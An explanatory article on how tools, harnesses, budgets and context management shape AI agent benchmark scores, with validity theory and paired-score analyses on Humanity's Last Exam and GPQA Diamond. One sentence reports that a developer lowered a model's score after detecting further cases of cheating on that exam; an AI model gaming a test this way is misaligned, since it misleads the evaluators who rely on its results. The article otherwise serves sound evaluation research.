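# Testing AI agents with and without tools: how the choice changes what a benchmark measures

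## Models, tools and harnesses: what an agent's score measures

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task over several steps, with a language model choosing each step. The model is a trained network that turns input text or images into output. On its own it cannot open a web page, run a program or save a file. Other software does these things when the model's output requests them, and returns the result to the model as further input. Anything outside the model that it can call in this way is a tool. The harness is the software that runs the model on the task. It writes the prompts, passes on the tool calls, manages memory and determines when to stop. Many researchers call the harness a "scaffold".

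Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the results. The published score usually carries the name of a model, but it also depends on the harness. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, define an agent as one model layer paired with one harness, and attribute its performance to the combination. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that a benchmark score is therefore the joint result of the model and every choice in the harness. They cite Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on a set of software-repair tasks in one harness and 55.4% in another.

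The word "harness" still causes confusion because of its older uses. Programmers used it for the scripts that run a piece of code under controlled conditions, and machine-learning researchers then used it for the program that feeds test items to a model and marks the answers. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) distinguishes both from the agent harness, which acts while the work is still going on. A test of agents normally has an outer program that hands out and marks the tasks and an inner program that drives the model. Here, "harness" means the inner program.

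### The agent loop

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own computer, is a simple example of the loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness first assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. Software converts this text into tokens, the small units that a model processes, and the model produces new tokens in reply. The reply is either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call, and the harness then ends the turn.

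The model executes nothing itself. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *How tool use works*, the model emits a structured request, and either the customer's code or Anthropic's servers run the operation. All the information the model receives about the world during a test therefore passes through software whose developer made a choice at each stage.

The harness developer chooses the prompt's instructions, the wording of the tool descriptions and how much of the task history to include. The harness then has to parse the model's reply. It can count a malformed tool call as a failed step, or return an error message and let the model try again. Before running a valid call, it may apply a time limit, a permission rule or a sandbox (a sealed-off environment in which the command can do no damage). If a program prints ten thousand lines, the harness can pass all of them to the model, only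 the last fifty or a summary.

The prompt grows with each round, and every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and exhaust the window. The harness in the benchmark paper *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) therefore checks the accumulated text after each tool result and compresses it before the next call if it exceeds a threshold. Its loop ends when the model gives an answer instead of another action. Many harnesses also limit steps, time or money. Under right-or-wrong marking, an agent that hits the limit gets the same zero as one that finishes with a wrong answer.

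### Kinds of tool

*What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the model, which the model uses by generating the call and its inputs. The paper sorts tools into perception, action and computation. A tester needs to divide them slightly more finely by what they supply, because each kind removes a different demand on the model.

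| What the tool supplies | Examples | What the model must do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Calculator, code interpreter | Work through every arithmetic step in writing |
| Information | Search engine, database query | Recall the fact from training |
| Memory | Notes file, store that lasts between sessions | Rely on whatever earlier text remains in view |
| Action on an environment | Command line, file editor, browser control | Describe the action without performing it |
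| Checking of answers | Test suite, compiler, proof checker | Judge its own answer by reasoning alone |

A single tool often belongs in several rows. Wang and colleagues give the example of a database query, which can compute a square root, read a record or insert a new one. A code interpreter is even harder to classify, because it can do arithmetic, run tests on a draft answer, save notes to a file and, if the machine has a network connection, fetch web pages. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs many models through several harnesses. They describe a general-purpose harness in which the model searches the internet by writing and running Python code. The description "code interpreter allowed" is therefore incomplete unless the tester also states what the interpreter can access.

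Wang and colleagues also distinguish tools that make a task easier, such as a calculator for sums a model could attempt anyway, from tools that make it possible, such as a clock, since a model cannot work out the current time from its training data. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) lists the weaknesses of a model without tools: its knowledge is frozen, it cannot act in the world, and it is often unreliable even at adding numbers. If a tester withholds the calculator, the score may fall by an amount that reflects the model's arithmetic, but without the clock any model would score zero. Wang and colleagues found that tools had brought little benefit to translation, summarisation and sentiment analysis by 2024, because the available tools were mostly other neural networks with no great advantage over the model calling them.

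### Reasoning time and context management

Two other things raise scores in ways that readers easily mistake for the effect of tools. One is reasoning time. The survey *Augmented Language Models* (2023) pragmatically defines reasoning as giving the model more computation steps before it answers. The model writes out intermediate working and continues from it without outside input, so a tool-free condition can include a great deal of reasoning. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, measured four OpenAI reasoning models of that period and found between 25 and 46 tokens of hidden reasoning for every token of visible answer. Long working can replace a calculator, though it uses more tokens and risks slips, but it cannot replace a search engine when the fact was never in the training data.

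The other is context management, meaning how a harness keeps, cuts or summarises the record of earlier steps that the model sees. Codex, for example, replaces a long conversation with a shorter list of items once it passes a set length, which engineers call compaction. An agent that has lost the record of a failed attempt may well repeat it, so context management can affect a score even though it adds no facts and does no calculations for the task. The effect can be large. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI attributed the higher scores on this puzzle benchmark to two context management settings, retained reasoning and compaction.

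These categories can be hard to separate. Automatic summaries of old steps by a harness are context management. If the model calls a notes tool instead, the same information may be preserved, but the test then also covers the model's choice of what to save. *Scaffolded Language Models with Language Supervision for Mixed-Autonomy* (2024) describes a "thinking tool", which the model calls to reflect during a task. The tool returns nothing from outside the model, so it seems more accurate to count this as reasoning time in the format of a tool call.

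Developers often change several of these things together. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web summary, describes one example, in which Anthropic ran its Claude Mythos Preview model on the expert-level question set of that name. The "no tools" run allowed reasoning only. The "with tools" run added web search, page fetching and code execution, as well as compaction every 50,000 tokens, up to a total of 3 million. The gap between the two scores reflects a real difference between the two systems, but we can't attribute all of it to the tools.

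### From closed-book questions to software agents

The choice between testing with and without tools is older than today's agents. In the 2010s, question-answering research was mostly open-book, meaning that a system retrieved passages, often from Wikipedia, and found the answer in them. In 2020 Adam Roberts, Colin Raffel and Noam Shazeer of Google tested how well a language model could answer questions without such passages, using only what it had learned in training. Researchers called this closed-book question answering.

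Models soon began to use calculators in mathematics tests. In 2021, OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems, and its researchers trained models to mark the calculations in their working so that software could fill in the results. At the end of that year, OpenAI presented WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to search and read web pages through a text-only browser. Meta's Toolformer followed in 2023 and learned to insert calls to several tools, including a calculator and a search engine, into its own text. Wang and colleagues treat its method as the basic pattern of tool use, in which the model writes a tool's name and inputs, a server runs the call, and the result replaces the call in the text.

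In software engineering, single calls then gave way to long sequences. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark from a group led at Princeton University, tested whether models could fix real faults in open-source programs. In its first baselines, the model received some retrieved files and had to produce a fix in one go. In 2024 the same group's SWE-agent let the model open files, edit them and run commands. Guo and colleagues credit SWE-agent with first showing empirically that redesigning the interface between agent and computer could substantially improve results without changing the model. Developers have since begun training the models themselves to plan and use tools.

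### The range of test conditions

In the simplest current tests, the model receives a question and returns one answer, with no tools and as much reasoning as the tester permits. A task with several moves needs at least a minimal harness, a simple program that is the same for every model. The ARC Prize Foundation, in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes such a set-up for its official leaderboard, where all models get the same short system prompt and no tools, and the model's latest reply is carried over to the next turn. de Macedo would not call a bare loop that only accumulates history an "agent harness", but for a tester it still counts as one because it determines what the model sees.

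With a general tool set, the tester adds search, code execution and file access but runs every model in the same harness. With native harnesses, the tester runs each model in the software its developer built for it, such as Claude Code for Anthropic's models. Anthropic reports that it has optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with the exact formats of certain tools, and that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing. A common harness with unfamiliar formats may therefore lower one model's score more than another's, even though the setup is identical for both.

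The most specialized harnesses are designed for the benchmark itself. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps their scores off its official leaderboard, arguing that they partly measure the human intelligence that went into the design. However, Gundlach and colleagues point out that many "specialist" harnesses in their data are quite general in what they offer. They also note that the measured benefit of any harness depends on the baseline, and that many would have looked far better against one without tool calls.

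Two harnesses can differ mainly in memory, so these conditions do not form a sequence in which each one adds tools to the last. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with notes it chose to keep and 99.9% with preserved reasoning and compaction, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### Why "no tools" is hard to guarantee

Most leading models run only on their developers' servers. A tester sends a request through an interface called an API and receives a response, but cannot inspect what happens in between. According to Anthropic's guide, a single request may trigger several web searches or code executions on the company's servers before any response arrives. The customer must first enable these tools, and the response lists what ran, but the tester is still relying on the company's description.

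Other operations are harder to detect. According to Sun and colleagues in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic typically withhold the tokens that their services generate during reasoning or tool execution. They say companies do this because raw traces are long and messy, competitors could copy from them, and hiding them lets a company replace a model or tool without changing the interface. The last reason should worry testers most, because the test condition could change between two runs with the same settings. Sun and colleagues are concerned with billing, however. They show that companies could use tools without disclosing it, but give no evidence that any company has done so in a benchmark run. The ARC Prize Foundation acknowledges that models on its own leaderboard could be using their own tools behind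 the API, even though it gives them none.

A setting on the company's side can also disable tools. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) reports 76.1% on that benchmark's public tasks and 72.9% in the official run on restricted ones. He lists the unseen tasks, an unstable API and OpenAI's zero-data-retention mode as likely causes of the difference, but does not separate their effects. The official run used that mode, which he says disables tool calling. This is hard to reconcile with Bolin's account, since Codex depends on tool calls and supports customers in the same mode. The restriction may have covered only some tools.

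What counts as "the model" has also changed. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its steps, began as a technique that outsiders applied to models. OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model, and the ARC Prize Foundation expects the best general harness ideas to be built into models too. A tester who needs to be certain what they are testing can run a model with published weights on their own machines. For a model behind an API, an outsider can truthfully report little more than "no tools enabled", with the date and settings.

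### One question under four conditions

Here is an invented question. "Take the population of Orrin Bay at its latest census. If it grows by 1.7% a year, and you round down to a whole person at the end of every year, what is it after 40 years?" Orrin Bay is a small town, and its census figure appears in one official table and almost nowhere else.

In a tool-free condition, the model has to recall the figure and then carry out forty multiplications in writing, rounding after each one. The usual compound-growth formula is shorter, but it skips the yearly rounding and typically gives a result a few dozen people too high, which a strict marker counts as wrong. A correct answer is good evidence of both recall and careful arithmetic, but a wrong one could come from a failure in either. If the census took place after the model's training ended, the question can only test whether the model reports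 that it lacks the figure.

If the tester adds a code interpreter with no network connection, a program of a few lines can calculate all forty years without arithmetic errors, so skill at long multiplication no longer matters. The model still has to remember the population and turn the rounding rule into correct code.

When the models also have web search, in a harness common to all of them, recall matters much less. A model must find the official table, tell the latest census from an older one or an estimate, and copy the right number into the program. The harness itself can now cause failures, for example by cutting off a long table just above the row for Orrin Bay.

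Finally, suppose that a harness developer knows that every question in the test combines an official statistic with a rule for projecting it, and writes instructions to find the government table first, code the rule as a loop, run it and check the rounding. The model no longer has to plan the solution. A high score shows that it can follow a good plan from someone who knew the type of question, but gives little reason to expect success on other types.

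Two simple additional runs would make the tool-free result easier to interpret. The first would include the population in the question, so that the model only has to do the calculation, and the second would test only whether the model can give the population.

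## Deciding what the score is meant to show

Testers should decide what they want to claim from a test before choosing which tools to provide. For the Orrin Bay question, they should withhold a code interpreter if they want to measure careful arithmetic, but provide one if they want to know whether the model could help a town planner, because a planner would have a spreadsheet open anyway.

Many designers are vague about what their benchmark's score is meant to show. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) sorted 33 agent benchmarks by how general an ability they cover, from one narrow task to any domain. They often had to guess which level the designers had in mind, and they note that this vagueness makes it hard to know what a good result means.

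People use agent scores to support at least four claims: that model A is better than model B, that models are getting closer to general intelligence, that a product will do a certain job, and that a model cannot do a certain dangerous thing. One number can rarely support all four, because the claims require different policies on tools.

### Validity and its two failures

Educational testers have terms for this problem. Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argued that validity is a property of what people conclude from a score, not of the test itself. A pupil's score on an arithmetic test can be good evidence that she can do arithmetic but poor evidence that she is ready for an engineering course. The ability the tester wants to measure is called the construct, and Messick names two main ways a test can fail to measure it.

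Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores rise or fall for reasons unrelated to that ability. It includes irrelevant difficulty, as when poor readers fail a test of subject knowledge because its prose is so dense, and irrelevant easiness, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test.

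A ban on tools mainly risks underrepresentation. If the construct is skill at research, a tool-free test leaves out finding sources and running calculations, which are part of that skill. Allowing tools mainly risks irrelevant variance. If the construct is knowledge of chemistry, a model that knows little chemistry can earn points by searching well. But a ban can also add irrelevant difficulty. A model that understands compound growth can still get a question wrong if it has to do forty long multiplications without a calculator. Messick holds that both threats are present in every assessment, so a designer has to decide which error would damage the claim more.

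A skill that is irrelevant to one claim can be essential to another. Messick gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas. A tester might reasonably exclude it from "mathematical knowledge", but American mathematics teachers included it in a broader construct called "mathematical power". Similarly, web search contaminates a measure of what a model knows but belongs in a measure of how well an agent investigates.

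School examinations faced a version of this choice when calculators became common. *Optional Use of Calculators on a Mathematical Test* (Dorans and Lawrence, 1994) examines how letting students use calculators on the SAT, the American college admission test, changed the difficulty of individual questions, some of which became unsuitable. For example, a long division question that tests division with pencil and paper tests very little when the student has a calculator.

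Their other study, on comparing scores, looked at about 1,900 high-school students who had calculators and about 1,860 who did not. Testing organisations often put different versions of an exam on one scale by giving the groups who take them a shared set of questions, called an anchor test. If one group does better on the anchor, the statistician concludes that it is more able and adjusts for that. But if only that group had calculators, part of the difference comes from the calculators, and the adjustment is wrong. Dorans and Lawrence concluded that the anchor needs the same calculator rule for everyone. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI models, for instance by linking this year's models to last year's through a benchmark on which only the newer ones had a code interpreter.

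Familiarity with the tool also matters. Hanson, Brown, Levine and Garcia found in 2001 that thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds who used their own calculators did significantly better than those given unfamiliar ones by the researchers. Two students may therefore not be working under equal conditions even if both have a calculator, and the same is true of two models that both have a search tool.

### Model A is better than model B

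To attribute a gap between two models' scores to the models themselves, a tester has to rule out other explanations. Both models need the same tools, harness and budget. If each runs in its developer's own software, the tester may credit one model with an advantage that came from its harness. A tool-free condition is the easiest to keep equal, and it suits claims about knowledge or reasoning. Claims about how well a model acts over many steps require testing both models with the same set of tools.

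*The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the whole field compare models in one standard framework that runs every benchmark and fixes how prompts, memory and tool calls work. These currently vary. In the paper's examples, one tool-use benchmark gives the model about 200 words of instructions, which only set the output format, while a general-purpose harness called smolagents gives it about 2,000, including worked examples and a procedure for making and revising plans. If testers report both results as the model's skill with tools, they credit the model with the quality of the instructions.

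The framework would let each benchmark choose its tasks and tools, so it does not settle whether a test should allow tools at all. Zhu and colleagues do argue that ordinary question-and-answer tests are not enough, because an agent's ability appears only over a series of decisions, including recovery from its own mistakes. They also want products such as Claude Code and Codex to be free to differ because, in their view, product developers are building the best complete system, while a model comparison should isolate one component. They compare the framework to a wind tunnel, which holds the air constant so that engineers can compare two wing shapes, even though it does not reproduce real flight.

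The weak point of this analogy is that developers train models on particular tool formats, whereas nobody trains a wing in a particular wind tunnel. Zhu and colleagues use a similar point against testing every model in a commercial product. They argue that running a competitor's model in Claude Code measures how well it works with software designed for another model. But smolagents, which they recommend as the standard, may also suit one model better than another, so the result supports only the narrower claim that A beats B in this harness. A tester could run both models in a second common harness to see whether the order changes. The standard would still be better than undisclosed differences, particularly as its designers want numbered versions and no direct comparison of scores across versions.

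A benchmark that fixes the harness also needs to fix the budget. Kapoor and colleagues compared elaborate agents with a simple baseline on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Some of the agents ran their code against example tests, reflected on failures and tried again. The baseline called the same model up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time, until the code passed. They found no significant difference in accuracy between the baseline and the best of the elaborate agents, one of which cost over 50 times as much. When a test includes a tool for checking answers, a higher score may only mean that the agent had the budget for more attempts.

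### Models are getting closer to general intelligence

The best-known argument for restricting help comes from François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles. In 2019 he proposed defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, quotes his distinction between intelligence, which he sees as a process, and skill, which is its output. For example, a chess program can play extremely well without being able to learn anything else.

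Chollet's definition of intelligence accounts for the knowledge a system had before the task (its priors), how much new information it received about the task (its experience), and how far the task required it to go beyond both. If two systems reach the same skill at a new task, the more intelligent one is the one that started with less knowledge relevant to it and needed less practice. A harness with a ready-made plan for the task adds to the priors, which raises the skill without making the model more efficient at learning. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded, objects to benchmark-specific harnesses for this reason.

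This happened with STeP, an agent that led the leaderboard of WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of six websites. It scored 35.8%, more than double the best agent in the original WebArena paper. Kapoor and colleagues found that STeP's developers had written fixed procedures for the benchmark's own tasks. For example, to reach a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, the agent added a preset ending to the web address. This is skill in Chollet's sense, but the developers did the learning rather than the agent.

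To support a claim about general intelligence, the tester should exclude task-specific help and use tasks that nobody could have prepared for. Otherwise, people will mistake engineers' knowledge of the benchmark for the model's general ability. The test conditions also have to stay the same over the years, or a change in the rules will look like progress in the models.

One objection to Chollet's view is that intelligence may be too broad an idea to reduce to efficiency in acquiring skills. *On a measure of intelligence* raises this doubt, although it accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. The criticism of the definition is fair, but a designer can measure the efficiency without settling what intelligence is.

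Developers can put knowledge into a model through training as well as through a harness, and this is a harder problem. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3, while solving a puzzle from an older ARC test, used the number code for colours that ARC files use, although the prompt had not mentioned it. The foundation concludes that ARC data is well represented in the model. A rule against special harnesses does not prevent this, so keeping the tasks secret and unlike anything public probably matters more for claims about general intelligence. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that the more general the claim is, the more the hidden tasks should differ from the public ones. Only 8 of the 33 benchmarks they examined had, or planned, hidden material that suited the benchmark's apparent aim.

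Chollet's argument also supports a ban on special help much better than a ban on general tools. A plain code interpreter contains no strategy for ARC puzzles. The foundation defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and using a new tool is surely one of those skills. A designer who bans general tools needs another reason, such as wanting to compare the agent with people who have no tools.

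### This product will do this job

Kapoor and colleagues distinguish two kinds of evaluation that often use the same leaderboard. Model evaluation is scientific research into what makes one model better than another. Downstream evaluation helps a company decide what to buy or build with. They argue that researchers have good reason to leave prices out, since prices change and large suppliers can charge less, but that a buyer needs to know them.

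The distinction also applies to tools, as one of their cases shows. NovelQA is a benchmark of questions about whole novels. A model can read the entire book, or a retrieval system can find the relevant passages and give it only those. The benchmark asks all the questions about a novel at once, so a model that reads the whole book processes it only once. Real readers would ask their questions one at a time, and the model would have to process the book again for each. In tests, the two methods were about equally accurate. Retrieval cost half as much when the questions were asked together, but less than a twentieth as much when they were asked singly. A company that relied on the benchmark would greatly underestimate how much money the retrieval tool saves.

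For this claim, the suitable test condition is the product as customers would use it, including its native harness, tools, price and limits. Messick notes that if a job requires reading as well as subject knowledge, a test that predicts job performance can properly reward both. For the same reason, a buyer need not separate the model's contribution from the harness developer's. Even STeP's fixed procedures could be a sensible purchase for a company that only uses those websites, though the procedures could fail if one of the sites changed its address format.

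The best objection to separate downstream tests is that every job is a little different and testing agents is expensive. Kapoor and colleagues calculate that running SWE-agent once on the more than 2,000 tasks in SWE-bench could cost over $8,000 at its developers' limit of $4 per task. Many buyers will therefore keep relying on model benchmarks, as the researchers acknowledge. A buyer can instead run a few dozen tasks from its own work, though such a small sample will reveal only large differences between products.

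Developers use models without tools to translate, summarise and sort text, so it would be wrong to dismiss tool-free tests altogether as unrealistic. But for coding agents, which edit files and run programs all day, a tool-free score leaves out most of what users pay for. If realism were the only standard, a test would need people in it as well as tools. Most agent benchmarks let the agent work with no human supervision, which is also unlike ordinary use. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success on hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%.

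Tool-free tests also help a developer work out why a product fails. The developer has to decide whether to replace the model or repair the software around it, and a score for the whole product doesn't show which one caused the failure.

### This model cannot do this dangerous thing

The claim that a model cannot do something harmful covers every attempt a determined person could make, including attempts with tools of that person's choosing. Failure in a tool-free test is weak evidence for this claim, because the model may have lacked only a program to run or a document to read, and a malicious user could supply both. The tester should therefore allow the tools that such a user could realistically obtain, and work hard to make them function. The wrong tool policy here gives false reassurance that the model is safe, which may be the most serious of the errors in this section.

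Small faults in a harness can produce the same error. A harness that rejects tool calls over a stray comma, as Zhu and colleagues describe, distorts the ranking when the test compares models, but in a safety test it could hide a dangerous ability.

The score also depends on how many attempts the tester allows. Kapoor and colleagues cite results for AlphaCode, a system that DeepMind built for programming competitions. A problem counted as solved if one of AlphaCode's ten best answers was correct. By that measure, its success rate rose from close to 0% at the first attempt to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. Anyone who can check answers automatically can use a model this way, so a tester who allows one attempt learns little about what many attempts would achieve.

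One genuine success, even without tools, refutes the claim that a model can't do a task, but repeated failures don't prove it, because a better tool might have worked. Zhu and colleagues defend controlled tests by comparing them to written examinations, and suggest that a candidate who fails the examination is unlikely to succeed in practice. They offer no evidence for this, and a safety team shouldn't rely on it. The team can report only that the model failed with the tools and effort used in the test. But if the testers write the decisive steps into the harness, a success may reflect their expertise, and they will overstate how much the model would help a user without that expertise.

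### Comparing models with people

When any of these claims includes a comparison with people, both sides should work under equal conditions. If a model with a code interpreter answers the Orrin Bay question correctly and an adult with a pencil makes a slip in year 23, the result shows the advantage of having a computer. If the adult has a spreadsheet and the model has no tools, the comparison is unfair to the model.

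Giving people and models the same tools does not guarantee equal conditions. A model that reasons at length can look back at its written working, so people in a tool-free test need paper. Even without a search engine, a model has learned from a vast amount of text, so no rule about tools can remove its advantage in a closed-book test of published facts. The ARC Prize Foundation deals with this by using puzzles that require only basic knowledge of things like objects and simple geometry, and by also testing people without outside tools. The calculator study by Hanson and colleagues suggests that each side should also know how to use its tools before the test begins.

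The designer also has to choose which resource to count. *ARC-AGI-3* compares the number of moves that people and models make in a game, and does not count any reasoning or tool calls between moves. Counting moves suits a claim about learning from few observations, but an employer would be more interested in hours and money.

For a claim about a job, equal conditions mean that each side has what it would normally have at work. An accountant should have her spreadsheet and reference books, and the product should have its native harness. This compares two ways of getting the work done, and is weak evidence of whether the model or the accountant is more intelligent. The table lists the condition that suits each claim and the mistake readers most often need to avoid.

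| Claim | Suitable condition | Typical misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Model A is better than model B | Same harness, tools and budget for both; tool-free if the claim concerns knowledge or reasoning alone | "A is better in every harness" |
| Models are getting closer to general intelligence | Unfamiliar, secret tasks; no task-specific help; the same rules every year | "The score rose, so the models became more general", when the rules or the harness changed |
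| This product will do this job | The product as sold, on tasks from the job, with its costs and usual human supervision | "The model leads the benchmark, so the product will work here" |
| This model cannot do this dangerous thing | The tools, effort and number of attempts that a determined user could manage | "It failed the test, so it lacks the ability" |
| The model matches or beats people | Equal tools and practice for a claim about ability; normal working tools for a claim about a job | "It is more able than people", when only the model had a computer |

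## Question-and-answer tests with and without tools

Many benchmarks have one correct answer per question, and they mark only the model's final answer and ignore its working. Tools can therefore greatly change which ability a score measures, even though the questions and marking stay the same.

### What search, code and checking replace

A model that can use a search engine doesn't need to recall facts. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, consists of 4,326 short factual questions, and without tools it measures little except what a model remembers from training. In *TIDE-Bench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scored 0.08 out of 1 on a 500-question version without tools. If the same model could search, its score would mostly reflect how well it finds and copies the right detail, as with the census figure for Orrin Bay. Search can also turn up the test's own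 answers.

GPQA Diamond is harder to answer by searching. It has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Skilled people from other fields answered only about a third of the wider GPQA set correctly, even with unrestricted web access and over half an hour per question. A search engine can supply a constant or a definition, but the model still has to do most of the reasoning.

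Code replaces hand calculation and can also replace mathematical insight. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students, who take it without calculators. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A much easier problem in the same style is to find the sum of all two-digit numbers that equal seven times the sum of their digits. A student would call the digits a and b, write 10a + b = 7(a + b), and find that a must be twice b. That leaves 21, 42, 63 and 84, which add up to 210. A program can try all ninety two-digit numbers, so whoever writes it doesn't need the equation. Many counting problems can be solved by brute force like this, so a tool-enabled AIME score partly measures skill at turning a problem into a search.

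When a model can check its answers with a tool, its score depends less on how well it predicts its own errors. It can use an interpreter to substitute an answer back into the problem, or a search engine to look for a second source. An overconfident model may then score as well as a cautious one if it runs the check and acts on the outcome.

### Paired scores on Humanity's Last Exam

Developers sometimes publish two scores for the same model, one with tools and one without. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, is a common choice for this. The web summary *Humanity's Last Exam* gives both scores for four models from early 2026.

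| Model | No tools | With tools | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 52.1% | 12.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 |

These figures are a third party's copies of the published ones, and at least one is slightly out of date. In the changelog to its Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic (2026) lowered that model's tool-enabled score from 53.1% to 53.0% after an improved detection system flagged three more cases of cheating.

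All four models did better with tools, and the choice of questions can't explain differences this large. Mythos Preview answered about 198 more questions correctly with tools than without. This gap would be more than four standard errors from zero even if the two runs had differed on as many questions as their scores allow.

The ranking of the models also changed, with Gemini 3.1 Pro second without tools and last with them. However, the summary lists the tools only for Mythos Preview, so Gemini may have had weaker tools.

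A score is hard to use if readers don't know whether the model had tools. The Decoder reports that the later Claude Opus 5 reached 53% on this exam, level with Claude Fable 5. That would be a large improvement over Opus 4.6's 40.0% without tools but no improvement over its 53.0% with them.

### Gains and losses on GPQA Diamond

Comparing two overall scores doesn't show how the results on individual questions differ. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) compared answers question by question. They ran three open models, Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma-4-31B-IT and Kimi-K2.6, in each of three open-source harnesses, OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and OpenCode. In the baseline, called Direct, each model gave a single response with no tools. The five answer-based tests were GPQA Diamond, AIME 26 (the thirty problems from 2026), a set of olympiad problems, a set of questions with images, and HLE-Verifiable, a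 version of Humanity's Last Exam with checkable answers. Every condition had the same limit of 131,072 tokens per model call, but the harnesses could make many calls.

All three harnesses lowered Qwen's score on all five tests. ZeroClaw raised Gemma's score on all five. OpenClaw raised Kimi's score on HLE-Verifiable and lowered it on GPQA Diamond. Gemma seems to have used ZeroClaw's tools very little. In Gemma's incorrect attempts on HLE-Verifiable, tool use averaged 1.3% of the steps. ZeroClaw's prompts may therefore have had more effect than its tools.

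The paired analysis starts from an identity:

tool-enabled score = tool-free score + gains − losses

A gain is a question the model gets wrong without tools and right with them, and a loss is the reverse. Using Direct, Qwen answered 159 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions correctly. The table gives the counts that Zhou and colleagues published and adds the net change and the result of a significance test.

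| System | Accuracy | Gains | Losses | Net | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 80.3% | – | – | – | – |
| OpenClaw | 66.2% | 8 | 36 | −28 | 0.00003 |
| OpenCode | 73.2% | 10 | 24 | −14 | 0.02 |
| ZeroClaw | 77.8% | 13 | 18 | −5 | 0.47 |
| Solved by at least one of the four | 88.4% | 16 | – | +16 | – |

For OpenClaw, the sum is 159 + 8 − 36 = 131, or 66.2% of 198.

The test is McNemar's exact test, which Zhou and colleagues applied only to their interactive tasks. It uses only the questions on which the two conditions disagree. If the harness made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. OpenClaw and Direct disagreed on 44 questions, and only 8 of them were gains. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in 100,000.

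ZeroClaw's 13 gains and 18 losses could easily be chance. But the 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from a loss of about 8 percentage points to a gain of about 3, so the results don't establish that ZeroClaw makes no difference. OpenCode's result is borderline. Its p-value of 0.024, from a paired test, is below the usual threshold of 0.05 but above 0.017, a more cautious threshold for three comparisons. An unpaired test, which treats the two scores as if they came from different questions, would give about 0.1. The paired test is more sensitive because it ignores the 164 questions on which OpenCode and Direct had the same result.

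Zhou and colleagues conclude that harnesses can add new solutions while lowering overall accuracy. The losses are good evidence that accuracy falls, at least for OpenClaw. The gains are weaker evidence of new solutions, because GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test. Direct missed 39 questions, and blind guessing among four options would get about 10 of them right. The harnesses got 8, 10 and 13 right. They may have solved some of these properly, but we can't tell from the counts alone.

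The combined result of 175 has a similar weakness. It combines four attempts by Qwen at each question, one per system, while Direct's 159 comes from a single attempt. The fair comparison would be the number of questions Direct solves at least once in four attempts. Repeating Direct would also show how many answers change between right and wrong under the same condition. Any test of tools needs this control because most models' answers vary somewhat from run to run.

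### Why a harness loses questions the model can answer

Some of the losses are probably failures to finish. Zhou and colleagues count a crash or a missing answer as incorrect, which is fair to a user but is a poor measure of reasoning. They stopped attempts after 9,300 seconds (about 2.6 hours) and later checked how shorter limits would have changed the scores. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, system and test, at least one shorter limit kept at least 99% of the accuracy. The exception was Qwen in OpenCode on GPQA Diamond, shown in the table above, so more time might have turned some of its 24 losses into correct answers.

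Failed attempts in OpenClaw were unusually long. Qwen's wrong attempts in OpenClaw used 11.9 times as many output tokens as its correct ones, compared with 2.2 times in Direct. On HLE-Verifiable, a tenth of Gemma's attempts in OpenClaw used 62.2% of all its output tokens, and none of them was correct. An average over successful attempts would leave these tokens out. On the same questions, OpenCode used 0.6% fewer output tokens than Direct but gave 140 correct answers to Direct's 164, so it used 16.5% more output tokens per correct answer.

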